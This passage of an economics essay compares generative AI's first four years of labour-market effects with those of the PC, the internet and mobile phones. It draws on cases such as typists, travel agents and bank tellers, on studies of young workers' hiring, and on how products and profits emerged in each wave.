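To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined US government descriptions of each occupation's tasks with records of who worked in each occupation from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, while nonroutine analysis and communication grew. The shift was small in the 1960s and sped up in each later decade. It was largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and it appeared among workers at every level of education. The economists calculated that changes in tasks could explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that came from changes within occupations, so counts of jobs by title miss much of computers'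 effect on work.

This is strong evidence, but it is still a correlation. The ideal test would compare two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers.

Much routine work was in middle-wage office and factory jobs. Deming (2015) describes how the labour market "hollowed out" from the 1990s as computers took over this work. Many people without degrees moved into food service, cleaning and security, where jobs were plentiful but badly paid.

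The line between routine and nonroutine work has since moved. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of tasks that no one could program, but machines now do both.

### Typists and travel agents

Typing was routine work, and the occupation shrank much as the model predicts. FRED's *Employed full time* shows 282,000 full-time typists and word processors in the United States in 2000 and 183,000 in 2006. By 2025 typists held only 40,400 jobs of any kind, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further fall of about a third by 2035. The Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* (2004) attributes the decline to scanning, voice recognition and electronic business. The PC had also made it easy for managers and engineers to type their own letters. People now type more than ever, but few are employed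 as typists.

The internet did something similar to travel agents, though not at first. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, shows 179,600 people working in American travel agencies in 1995, when the internet opened fully to commerce. Employment rose to 191,600 in 1997 and was still 185,200 in 2000, but fell to 129,400 by 2004. A forecaster who looked only at employment in 1997 would have concluded that the web was good for travel agencies.

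Travel agents had mainly sold access to airlines' booking systems, and the web gave that access to everyone. The number of agencies peaked in 1994, and airlines began to cut agents' commissions in 1995, but agencies' total sales kept growing until 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, the industry's output fell by 13.1 percent and hours worked by 7 percent. In 2002 output hardly changed, but hours fell by another 13.2 percent. The attacks clearly caused much of the initial drop, but the further cut in hours after output had steadied suggests that agencies needed fewer people for the same business, partly because internet-only firms had no local offices to staff.

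The number of travel agents fell along with the industry. The government's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 124,030 travel agents. By 2014 there were about 74,100, according to Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*. The first count left out the self-employed, so the true fall was probably larger. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects little or no change over the next decade. One possible reason, according to the Travel Weekly article, is that some customers get so frustrated by the number of travel websites that they go back to an agent.

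### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and the machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Yet the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* reports that the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010.

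Bessen gives two reasons. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The remaining tellers also became more valuable to banks, because they spent less time counting money and more time selling loans and other services.

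His first reason does not fully explain the figures. If tellers per branch fell to 65 percent of their old number and branches rose to 143 percent, urban branches employed 93 percent as many tellers as before (0.65 × 1.43). New branches made up for most of the loss, so any growth in tellers over those years must have come from elsewhere. Cash machines were also only one reason for the new branches. Another was that Congress made it much easier in 1994 for banks to open branches in other states.

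Still, the mechanism is real and much older than computers. Bessen notes that in the nineteenth century power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose. For that to happen, output had to grow more than fiftyfold. People bought that much more cloth when it became cheaper because they had owned so few clothes. Demand for bank branches had much less room to grow.

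The number of tellers did eventually fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035. Sources disagree about how many there were in 2010. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since then at nearly 30 percent, but it is more than 40 percent if there were 600,000 tellers that year.

This time banks were closing branches, and Adams and Sherlund find in *Where's the Branch?* that the number fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but customers who can photograph a cheque with a phone have little reason to visit one. Newer cash machines can also issue cards and spot forged notes, so each remaining branch needs fewer staff. Rifkin was right that the number of tellers would fall, but it rose for years after his deadline, then fell in large part because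 of a kind of phone that did not exist when he wrote. Employment can therefore hold up for decades under one form of automation and then fall because of the next.

### Computers, broadband and pay

Employment figures don't measure what the remaining jobs pay. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), the economist Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work in the 1980s earned 10 to 15 percent more than similar workers who did not. He estimated that the spread of computers could explain a third to a half of the growth in the pay advantage from education over those years.

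John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke repeated the exercise with German surveys that also asked about other tools. In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), they found a similar pay premium for using computers, calculators, telephones and pencils, and for sitting down at work. Handing a labourer a pencil would not raise his pay, so the premium must largely reflect the kind of person who gets a desk job. They showed that comparing users with non-users cannot measure the effect of computers on pay, though computers may still have affected it. The same problem applies to reports that workers who use AI earn more.

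Norway later provided a better test. A public programme with limited funds brought broadband to different places at different times in the 2000s, so economists could compare firms and workers before and after it arrived. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad, 2015) found that broadband raised the productivity and pay of skilled workers and left unskilled workers worse off. As the task model predicts, broadband helped people do abstract, nonroutine work and replaced some who did routine work.

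The pay gap between the best-paid workers and the rest also widened within occupations. Bessen's example is graphic design, where the web and then the smartphone each required new skills that most design schools did not teach. Designers who taught themselves could earn six-figure salaries, while the pay of the typical designer, who still worked mainly in print, hardly changed in thirty years.

Part of the rise in American inequality was probably not due mainly to computers. David Card and John DiNardo pointed out in 2002 that wage inequality grew most in the early 1980s, when few people had PCs, and then levelled off in the 1990s, although computers were improving as fast as ever. The falling real value of the minimum wage fits the timing of the early 1980s rise better.

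Results from poorer countries are more encouraging. From the late 2000s, undersea cables brought fast internet to the coasts of Africa, and places already connected to the land network got it at once. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen compared people in those places with people farther from the network, before and after the cables arrived, in twelve countries. Employment rose by about 3 to 13 percent, depending on the survey, and they found little sign that the jobs had moved from unconnected places. Skilled occupations grew most, but people with little schooling also gained. New firms opened, and some existing ones became more productive and exported more. Fast internet helped less educated workers in Africa but hurt them in Norway, perhaps because Africa had less routine office work to replace and more unmet demand.

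### How quickly new kinds of work appeared

Tyson's argument depended on jobs that did not yet exist. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller counted such jobs by comparing editions of the US Census Bureau's index of reported job titles to see when each title first appeared. About 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had jobs whose titles the index did not list in 1940.

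The 60 percent share took 78 years to build up. If the share of workers in old titles shrank at a constant rate, about 11 percent of workers would have moved into new kinds of work each decade, too slowly to help a typist who lost her job in 2001. The index may also record new work late, because a title has to become common enough before the census lists it. But some new titles are only narrower names for old work, so the 60 percent probably overstates how much work is new.

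Between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then more of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. The economists also found that automation has eroded demand for labour faster since 1980 than it did before, while the innovations that create new work have not sped up to match. Tyson was right about the total number of jobs, but the people who had lost the old jobs could not get many of the new ones. Whether AI could take over the new tasks too is a separate question.

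### Lasting losses for some workers

Leontief once used a prosperous Iowa farm to show how painless mechanisation could be. The family worked fewer hours than it had fifty years earlier and lived better, because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist points out that Leontief left out the neighbouring families, most of whom had left the land. Farming employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the early 1930s but only 2 or 3 percent by 1982. National employment recovered from that change, as it later did from the PC and the internet, but some people can permanently lose out even when total employment grows.

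In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s when their firms ran into trouble. Several years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Recession and foreign competition explain many of those layoffs, so the study measures how much losing a long-held job reduces earnings but doesn't estimate how many jobs were lost to computers.

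*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), a Swedish study by Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the effect of technology. It compared people whose occupations shrank after the mid-1980s with similar people whose occupations did not. Those in shrinking occupations lost, on average, a surprisingly small 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013, but those who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost 8 to 11 percent. Sweden retrains displaced workers more generously than most countries do, so losses elsewhere may well have been larger.

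Occupations can also shrink without layoffs, as Nora and Minc expected of French banks. Existing staff keep their jobs until they leave or retire, and the people who lose out are those the firm would otherwise have hired. The Burning Glass Institute found that advertisements for teller jobs had fallen by almost two thirds since 2010, about twice as steeply as the number of tellers. Teller jobs had long given people without degrees a way into banking. Studies that follow displaced workers leave out people who were never hired.

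## AI's effect on jobs at the same age

Generative AI is four years old, so economists can compare its early years with those of the PC and the internet. The labour market as a whole looks calm, but slower hiring, which earlier closed bank teller jobs to newcomers, may now be affecting young Americans in jobs that AI can partly do.

### The Yale comparison

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has made the most direct comparison. It tracks the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations it can do, and the mix would change faster than usual.

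They measure the change with a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at start|

D is half the sum (Σ) of the changes in each occupation's share of all workers, ignoring whether each share rose or fell. If an economy has only clerks, carers and programmers, and their shares go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 45, 32 and 23 percent, the changes are 5, 2 and 3 points. These add up to 10, so D is 5 percent. The formula halves the sum because every point that one occupation loses is gained by another and would otherwise be counted twice. A D of 5 percent means that one worker in twenty would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

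The researchers restart the index at the start of each wave, using 1984 for computers, 1996 for the internet and November 2022 for generative AI. They published their first results in October 2025 and summarised them in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of jobs changed slightly faster than in the same period of the earlier waves. CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025) put the difference from the internet's first years at 1 percent, presumably one point on the index. The faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the main cause.

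The latest update, from 14 October 2026, reached much the same conclusion, even though AI had improved a great deal in the intervening year and many more people were using it at work. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the researchers found no connection between their measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix had not clearly tracked AI's arrival.

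The start date for computers is debatable, because a quarter of American workers already used one by 1984. If PCs disrupted occupations more as they spread, Yale is comparing AI's first years with a later, more disruptive stage of the PC. Starting in 1981, with the IBM PC, would not be clearly better, because the deep recession that followed also moved people between occupations.

A bigger difficulty is that the earlier periods were unusually calm. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period for American occupations in nearly 150 years. The internet arrived in the middle of it. Computers and the internet affected typists and travel agents but hardly changed the overall mix of occupations. According to a Brookings review of the research, occupations changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several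 earlier decades, but less than in the 1910s, 1940s or 1950s, when people were leaving farms for factories and offices. So AI's slight lead over the internet means little, and the index evidently responds weakly to a general-purpose technology in its early years.

### What the index can miss

The Yale researchers warn in Brookings that their method would clearly detect a burning house but might miss "a small fire starting on the stove." For example, if an occupation with 1 percent of all workers loses a fifth of its share, its share falls by 0.2 points and the other shares rise by a total of 0.2 points. D therefore rises by only 0.2 points, even though the loss would be a disaster for people in that occupation.

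The index also doesn't account for age. If a company hires a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old one, D stays the same. The index doesn't measure changes in what people do within an occupation either, and those changes were a large part of computers' effect on work.

Even a fairly strong effect of AI would be hard to see so far. Americans use AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours. If it cut the labour needed in those hours by 10 percent, and employers responded entirely by employing fewer people, they would need about 0.6 percent fewer workers. If all the losses fell on a few occupations, D would rise by about 0.6 points at most, less than the roughly one-point gap that the researchers were unwilling to attribute to AI.

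They therefore also looked at exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up substantially. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the shares of workers in jobs with low, medium and high exposure had been stable since early 2023. AI could help with about 25 to 35 percent of the tasks in unemployed people's previous jobs, and this share was no higher for those who had been out of work longer.

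Measures of actual use are less settled. The researchers tried to estimate what share of Americans work in occupations where people mainly use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to automate tasks. They got about 70 percent if they ignored tasks missing from Anthropic's data, and a few percent if they assumed that nobody used AI for those tasks. This range is too wide to support a strong claim about jobs in either direction.

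Company announcements do not settle the matter either. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 55,000 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5 percent of the total. That figure may be too high. Martha Gimbel, director of the Budget Lab, points out that a chief executive would rather tell investors that the world is changing than admit to managing the company badly.

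### Young workers in payroll records

The strongest evidence that AI has affected some jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed firms that stayed in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The economists ranked occupations by exposure to AI, divided them into five groups, and compared people of the same age in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

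The economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young people in the more exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent below the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

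Most of this gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations added little to it. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them do the tasks. The economists suggest that AI is good at reproducing written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. This is close to Polanyi's point, applied to age instead of occupation.

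Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) also found suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers had slowed in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The slowdown may extend beyond younger workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall. The size of the shortfall also depends on which years are used to calculate the trend.

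### Was it AI?

David Deming, one of the economists behind the adoption surveys, doubts that AI is causing young people's trouble finding work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), he says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a likelier cause. OPB also describes a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely. This seems plausible, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. But many remote jobs are also exposed to AI, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

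The timing is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but that cause does not explain as well why the gap has kept widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after accounting for remote work and occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, and after excluding technology firms. They also found that by November 2022 the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later decline was more than the reversal of a temporary boom.

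But they acknowledge serious weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they compare only occupations with similar levels of education. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may mainly affect graduates' work, in which case this comparison removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

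### New graduates in 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, the effect should be easiest to see among people who have just left college. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. It covered June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Because this group's unemployment rate is always nearly two percentage points higher in these months than in the rest of the year, the paper compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

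Unemployment among new graduates did not spike. Fairlie and Wu found no rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees that they could distinguish from chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rate for new graduates had gone from 7 to 9 percent while the rate for young people without degrees had gone from 9 to 10. The general state of the economy would not explain the one extra point.

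The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Unemployment was somewhat higher in occupations that allow remote work, though, which fits Deming's explanation.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a US Census Bureau study, found much more harm. It measured each college major's exposure by how exposed the occupations its graduates had usually entered were. A computer science graduate would therefore count as exposed whatever job they took. Using records that link graduates to their later jobs and pay, the study found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the most exposed majors, partly because more of them went into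 lower-paying sectors.

### How all three results can be right

A graduate who would have become a junior programmer in 2021 might instead take a job in a café in 2026. Fairlie and Wu would count her as employed, so their figures would not change. The Census study would show her as employed but with lower earnings. The ADP records would show one fewer young person in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one, if both employers were in the sample and both jobs were full-time.

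The last case shows why a relative gap can overstate lost employment. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 50 move from exposed jobs to the others. Exposed employment is then 950 and other employment 1,050, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody is out of work. The 11 percent absolute fall in exposed jobs is therefore a better guide than the 19 percent relative gap to how many openings disappeared, although it does not show what happened to the people who would have filled them.

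Averaging across majors can also hide an effect. If a fifth of all graduates came from the most exposed majors, a 5-point drop in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point. A household survey that reaches relatively few recent graduates could easily miss that. The comparison groups may hide some of the effect too, because older graduates often work in exposed occupations. If AI made it harder for recent and older graduates to find work by the same amount, comparing them would show no effect.

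The studies also cover different people at different times. The Census economists had a draft in June 2026, before that year's graduates had begun their first summer of work, so they studied earlier graduates. The ADP economists counted everyone aged 22 to 25 with a full-time job, with or without a degree. Because of these differences, the results are compatible, but that does not prove AI caused any of them. Most likely, young people have fewer openings in the occupations most exposed to AI, and most of them find other work, often for less money. AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody has yet shown how large a part.

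### Pay, and a study from Denmark

There is less evidence on pay, and it is less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base salaries hardly had. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, reported that real wage growth after 2023 declined by 6.7 percent in occupations where people used Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. It compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025.

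There is reason to doubt that their estimate isolates the effect of AI. The decline was largest among low-paid workers, at 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large raises as the economy reopened after the pandemic, so their pay growth would probably have slowed anyway, though that may not explain the whole difference between occupations.

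Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 firms in Denmark during 2023 and 2024. They found no significant effect of AI tools on wages or hours worked, according to Digital Applied (2026). Their study is useful because it looked at people who had adopted AI, whereas most American studies infer AI's effect from a worker's occupation. One would expect this result if AI saves the average worker as little time as the South Korean survey found, which is hardly enough for an employer to cut a job or change anyone's pay. But the Danish data end in 2024, before AI could finish long assignments with little supervision, and a study of existing employees cannot show whether firms stopped hiring new ones.

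### What the earlier waves would predict at four

Based on the earlier waves, a forecaster would expect AI to have had little visible effect on jobs by now. The commercial internet was four years old in 1999, but American travel agencies did not begin cutting large numbers of jobs until after 2000. The IBM PC was four years old in 1985, and it had not suddenly changed the long decline of routine work. Someone who judged either technology by national employment at that age would have been right about total employment for the next decade or more, but would have missed the coming changes in particular occupations.

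Travel agencies made many of their cuts during and just after the slump of 2001, so a recession might reveal more about AI's effect on jobs than another few years of growth. Gimbel told Rogelberg that a recession would be AI's next big test in the labour market, because it would give firms a reason to adopt AI on a large scale. The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out.

So the calm national figures fit a slow, familiar path. They would also fit the early part of a much larger change. Suppose that national employment would look calm after four years in 95 percent of ordinary waves and in 80 percent of waves that later turn out to be much larger. These figures are invented, but they reflect how little of people's work AI has done so far. If a forecaster had given the larger change a probability of 10 percent, four calm years should lower that only to

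(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.935, or about 8.6 percent.

The same evidence counts much more strongly against forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has, according to Fairlie and Wu.

Four years may also be the wrong age to use for AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu also quote, said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. He has money in AI companies and was defending AI against blame for layoffs, but the systems of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026. If AI could not do whole jobs until late 2025, most of the employment data come from before the relevant period, and the comparison with 1985 or 1999 treats AI as older than it is.

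The gap among young workers is the main feature of the current figures that could not be clearly predicted from the earlier waves. Earlier technologies may not have produced such a gap this early in their spread, or employers may have hired fewer beginners then too without anyone noticing. Economists studying the PC in 1985 had no monthly payroll records from millions of workers, sorted by age and occupation, so they could not have seen a similar gap in a few occupations even if there was one.

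## Which products and businesses came out of each wave

Four years of employment figures are weak evidence of how a new technology will affect work, partly because the products that will change work the most may not exist yet. In 1999, four years after the internet opened fully to commerce, Google did not yet sell advertising. In 2011, four years after the iPhone's release, Uber operated in only a handful of cities. Forecasters would like to know whether such products arrive in a regular order.

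Evans suggests that people start by using a new technology to do old things better. Next they may find things that only the new technology makes possible, and sometimes they change what an industry is. Supermarkets, for example, began scanning barcodes in 1974, and automated stock-keeping later let the average American store carry about five times as many products.

### Five products and their dates

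The table applies this sequence to one product from the PC wave, two from the internet and two from mobile phones.

| Product | Old work done better | Newly possible | Industry changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Ledgers recalculated in seconds, 1979 | Cheap answers to "what if" questions, 1979 | Doubtful |
| Web search | Directories of websites, 1994 | Ranking pages by the links to them, 1998 | Advertising sold by the click, early 2000s |
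| Online music | Songs sold as downloads, 2003 | Unlimited listening for a monthly fee, 2001 | Most record revenue from streaming, 2019 |
| Ride-hailing | Limousines booked by phone, 2010 | Rides from people driving their own cars, 2012 | More app rides than taxi rides in New York, 2017 |
| Mobile money | Cash sent home by text message, 2007 | Savings accounts and loans by phone, 2012 | 40 agents for every cash machine in Kenya, about 2016 |

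Dan Bricklin thought of the spreadsheet program while studying at Harvard. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) reports that his teachers thought he was wasting his time, because they considered the PC a toy and managers had secretaries and accountants for that sort of work. VisiCalc, which he wrote with Bob Frankston, kept the rows and columns of an accountant's ledger. *Bringing Design to Software* explains that a cell could also hold a formula, so changing one number changed every number that depended on it. The program did a day's work in seconds. Clients then began asking their accountants what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less (APR, 2015).

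The same program did old work better and made something new possible. Levy wrote five years later that spreadsheets were fundamentally changing how American businesses worked. But accountants kept selling much the same service, so the spreadsheet probably did not change what their industry was.

Search fits the sequence better. Yahoo's staff sorted websites into categories, much as librarians sort books. Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which nobody could have done before the web. Google then let advertisers bid on search terms and charged them only when someone clicked. American newspapers lost about four fifths of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2020, though free classified sites and social networks also took much of it.

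Music partly reverses the order. Evans contrasts two questions, "What if I don't have to buy a CD?" and "what if I can get all the music there is?" The second is bolder, but Napster made it possible first, in 1999, by letting people copy almost any song from one another for free, mostly illegally. Rhapsody sold unlimited listening legally from 2001, two years before Apple opened its download store, but it stayed small. Record companies' worldwide revenue fell by about 40 percent between 1999 and 2014, then more than doubled over the next ten years as people with smartphones subscribed to services such as Spotify. After inflation, revenue is still below its 1999 level. Evans's sequence therefore describes when products became large businesses better than when somebody first tried them.

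### Mobile money in Kenya

The phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a money transfer service, in Kenya in March 2007, three months before the iPhone went on sale. Users handed cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, and could then send the money to another phone by text message, even from the cheapest phones. Safaricom and its partner Vodafone had first tested the system as a way to repay small loans, but people in the trial used it to send money to one another.

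Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all households in Kenya, out of extreme poverty, and had led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation. They compared households that had gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those that had gained few, and looked at how both were living in 2014. They did not compare users with non-users because users tended to be richer to begin with. Their method relied on Safaricom having signed up its early agents so fast that local prosperity had little effect on where the agents were. Among households headed by women, those that had gained six agents consumed about 18.5 percent more per person than those that had gained none.

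The poverty figure is less reliable than it looks. It scales up the results of a survey that lost 35 percent of its households outside Nairobi and dropped Nairobi altogether. Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, adds that the survey left out the poorest areas of the north, and that agents had spread faster where more people already used banks. He also points to a less publicised result, that Suri and Jack found no overall gain when they looked at the change in each household's consumption since 2008. Households headed by women gained, while those headed by men lost slightly. Gubbins suggests that relatives may have been sending more money to women raising children alone. That would still be a benefit, but it would mean that M-Pesa mainly helped people share income rather than earn more of it.

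### Ideas that failed and leaders that lost their place

Looking only at successful products makes each wave seem more orderly than it was. Evans lists ideas that people in the industry once took seriously and have mostly forgotten. PointCast, released in 1996, showed news and advertisements on idle office screens. News Corporation reportedly offered $450 million for it in 1997, and its owners sold it two years later for about $7 million. Yahoo, Excite and other portals tried to become the sites where people started and spent their time online. Excite turned down a chance to buy Google in 1999, reportedly for $750,000, and Excite's parent company was bankrupt by 2001. WAP, a stripped-down web for mobile phones, arrived in 1999, when phones had tiny screens and slow connections billed by the minute.

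PointCast and WAP were bad products based on good ideas. Phones now send people news alerts all day, and most people browse the web on a phone. A forecaster in 1999 who expected people to use the web on their phones would have been right, but might well have lost money by investing in WAP.

Leading companies were no safer. VisiCalc was the first program that many people bought a computer to run, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Its publisher was the largest software company from 1979 to 1983, ahead of Microsoft, according to *VisiCalc 1979*. Then Lotus 1-2-3 earned $53 million in its first year and $156 million in its second (the Wall Street Journal, 2019). Meanwhile, VisiCalc's developers were fighting a lawsuit with their publisher. Their firm's revenue fell by almost 75 percent in a year, to $3 million in 1984, and they sold what was left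 to Lotus in 1985 (EBSCO). Microsoft's Excel later displaced Lotus. Netscape lost the web browser market within a few years of creating it. Nokia sold more than a third of the world's phones when the iPhone came out, but by 2013 it had agreed to sell its phone business.

### Taxis and hotels

Evans compares New York's taxis with America's hotels to show that new competitors can affect industries very differently. Yellow cabs made about 400,000 trips a day in early 2015. By 2024 they made just over 100,000, while Uber and Lyft together made over 600,000. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, also became very large, but American hotels still earn several times as much from rooms as Airbnb takes in bookings across North America.

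Apps let amateurs compete with both taxi drivers and hotels, but New York's yellow cabs suffered more. The most likely reason is that the city had limited their number for decades. A cab licence sold for more than $1 million in 2014, and its value depended on passengers having few alternatives. By 2018 some licences sold for less than $200,000. No comparable limit protected hotels, and many of their guests wanted a reception desk, a predictable room and a central location, which a spare flat may not offer. Cities also restricted short-term rentals. This explanation is easier to give now than it would have been in 2012, when a forecaster could easily have expected the two industries to suffer alike.

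### Who earned the money

Mobile data traffic has grown several hundredfold since 2010. The phone networks that carry it take in about a trillion dollars a year, but Evans argues that other companies invented the uses and captured the value. Apple earned most of the profit from making phones, Apple and Google took a commission on apps, and Google and Meta sold the advertising. Microsoft and Intel similarly earned far higher margins in the PC wave than most PC makers.

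The networks did badly because one company's data service is much like another's. A customer who switches loses almost nothing, since she can still reach the same websites and friends. Microsoft had a much stronger position, because people wanted the operating system that ran the most programs, and programmers wrote for the one that most people had.

Evans thinks the companies that make AI models may become like the phone networks. Their models perform similarly for most everyday uses, one person's use of a model gives others little reason to use the same one, and the companies charge by the amount of text processed, as networks once charged by the megabyte. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects people to buy intelligence on a meter, like water or electricity. Investors might take that as a warning, because utilities usually capture little of the value from new uses of what they supply.

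One weakness of the comparison is that AI companies also sell the finished products. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, whereas no phone network owned Facebook or Uber. AI companies' revenue has also grown so fast that, according to Carollo and colleagues, they now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Evans accepts that AI companies can charge high prices while demand exceeds supply, but doubts that this will last.

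### The telecoms crash and AI spending

The firms that built the internet's cables did far worse than the mobile networks. After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, new carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre for customers they did not yet have. American telecoms companies' capital spending peaked at about $120 billion in 2000.

In *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, Powell (2002), the telecom industry's chief regulator, said that by October 2002 the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value, and by some estimates owed nearly $1 trillion. More than 60 companies had gone bankrupt. He blamed earlier regulators for encouraging weak competitors, and investors for ignoring what they knew or should have known about the industry's prospects. The Nasdaq share index, which included many Internet companies, also fell by 78 percent between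 March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent.

Amazon and the fibre-optic cables laid during the boom survived the dot-com crash. Investors lost money, but most of what they had funded remained available to internet users. New owners bought the fibre cheaply, and the low price of carrying data later helped services such as YouTube.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Adjusted for inflation, that is about three times what American telecoms companies spent in 2000, though some of it goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

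Relative to GDP, American AI investment may now be nearly as large as the rise in computing investment during the dot-com boom. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimated that American investment in data centres and chip factories had reached about 1 percent of GDP by mid-2025, half the size of the dot-com rise. But the four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If all American AI investment has grown at that rate, it is now about 1.75 percent of GDP.

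Unlike the carriers of 2000, these companies had large profits to spend. But their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That is closer to 1999, when traffic was also growing fast, than to 2002, when networks had far too much capacity. But companies are making commitments that will outlast the present shortage. Google alone has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases.

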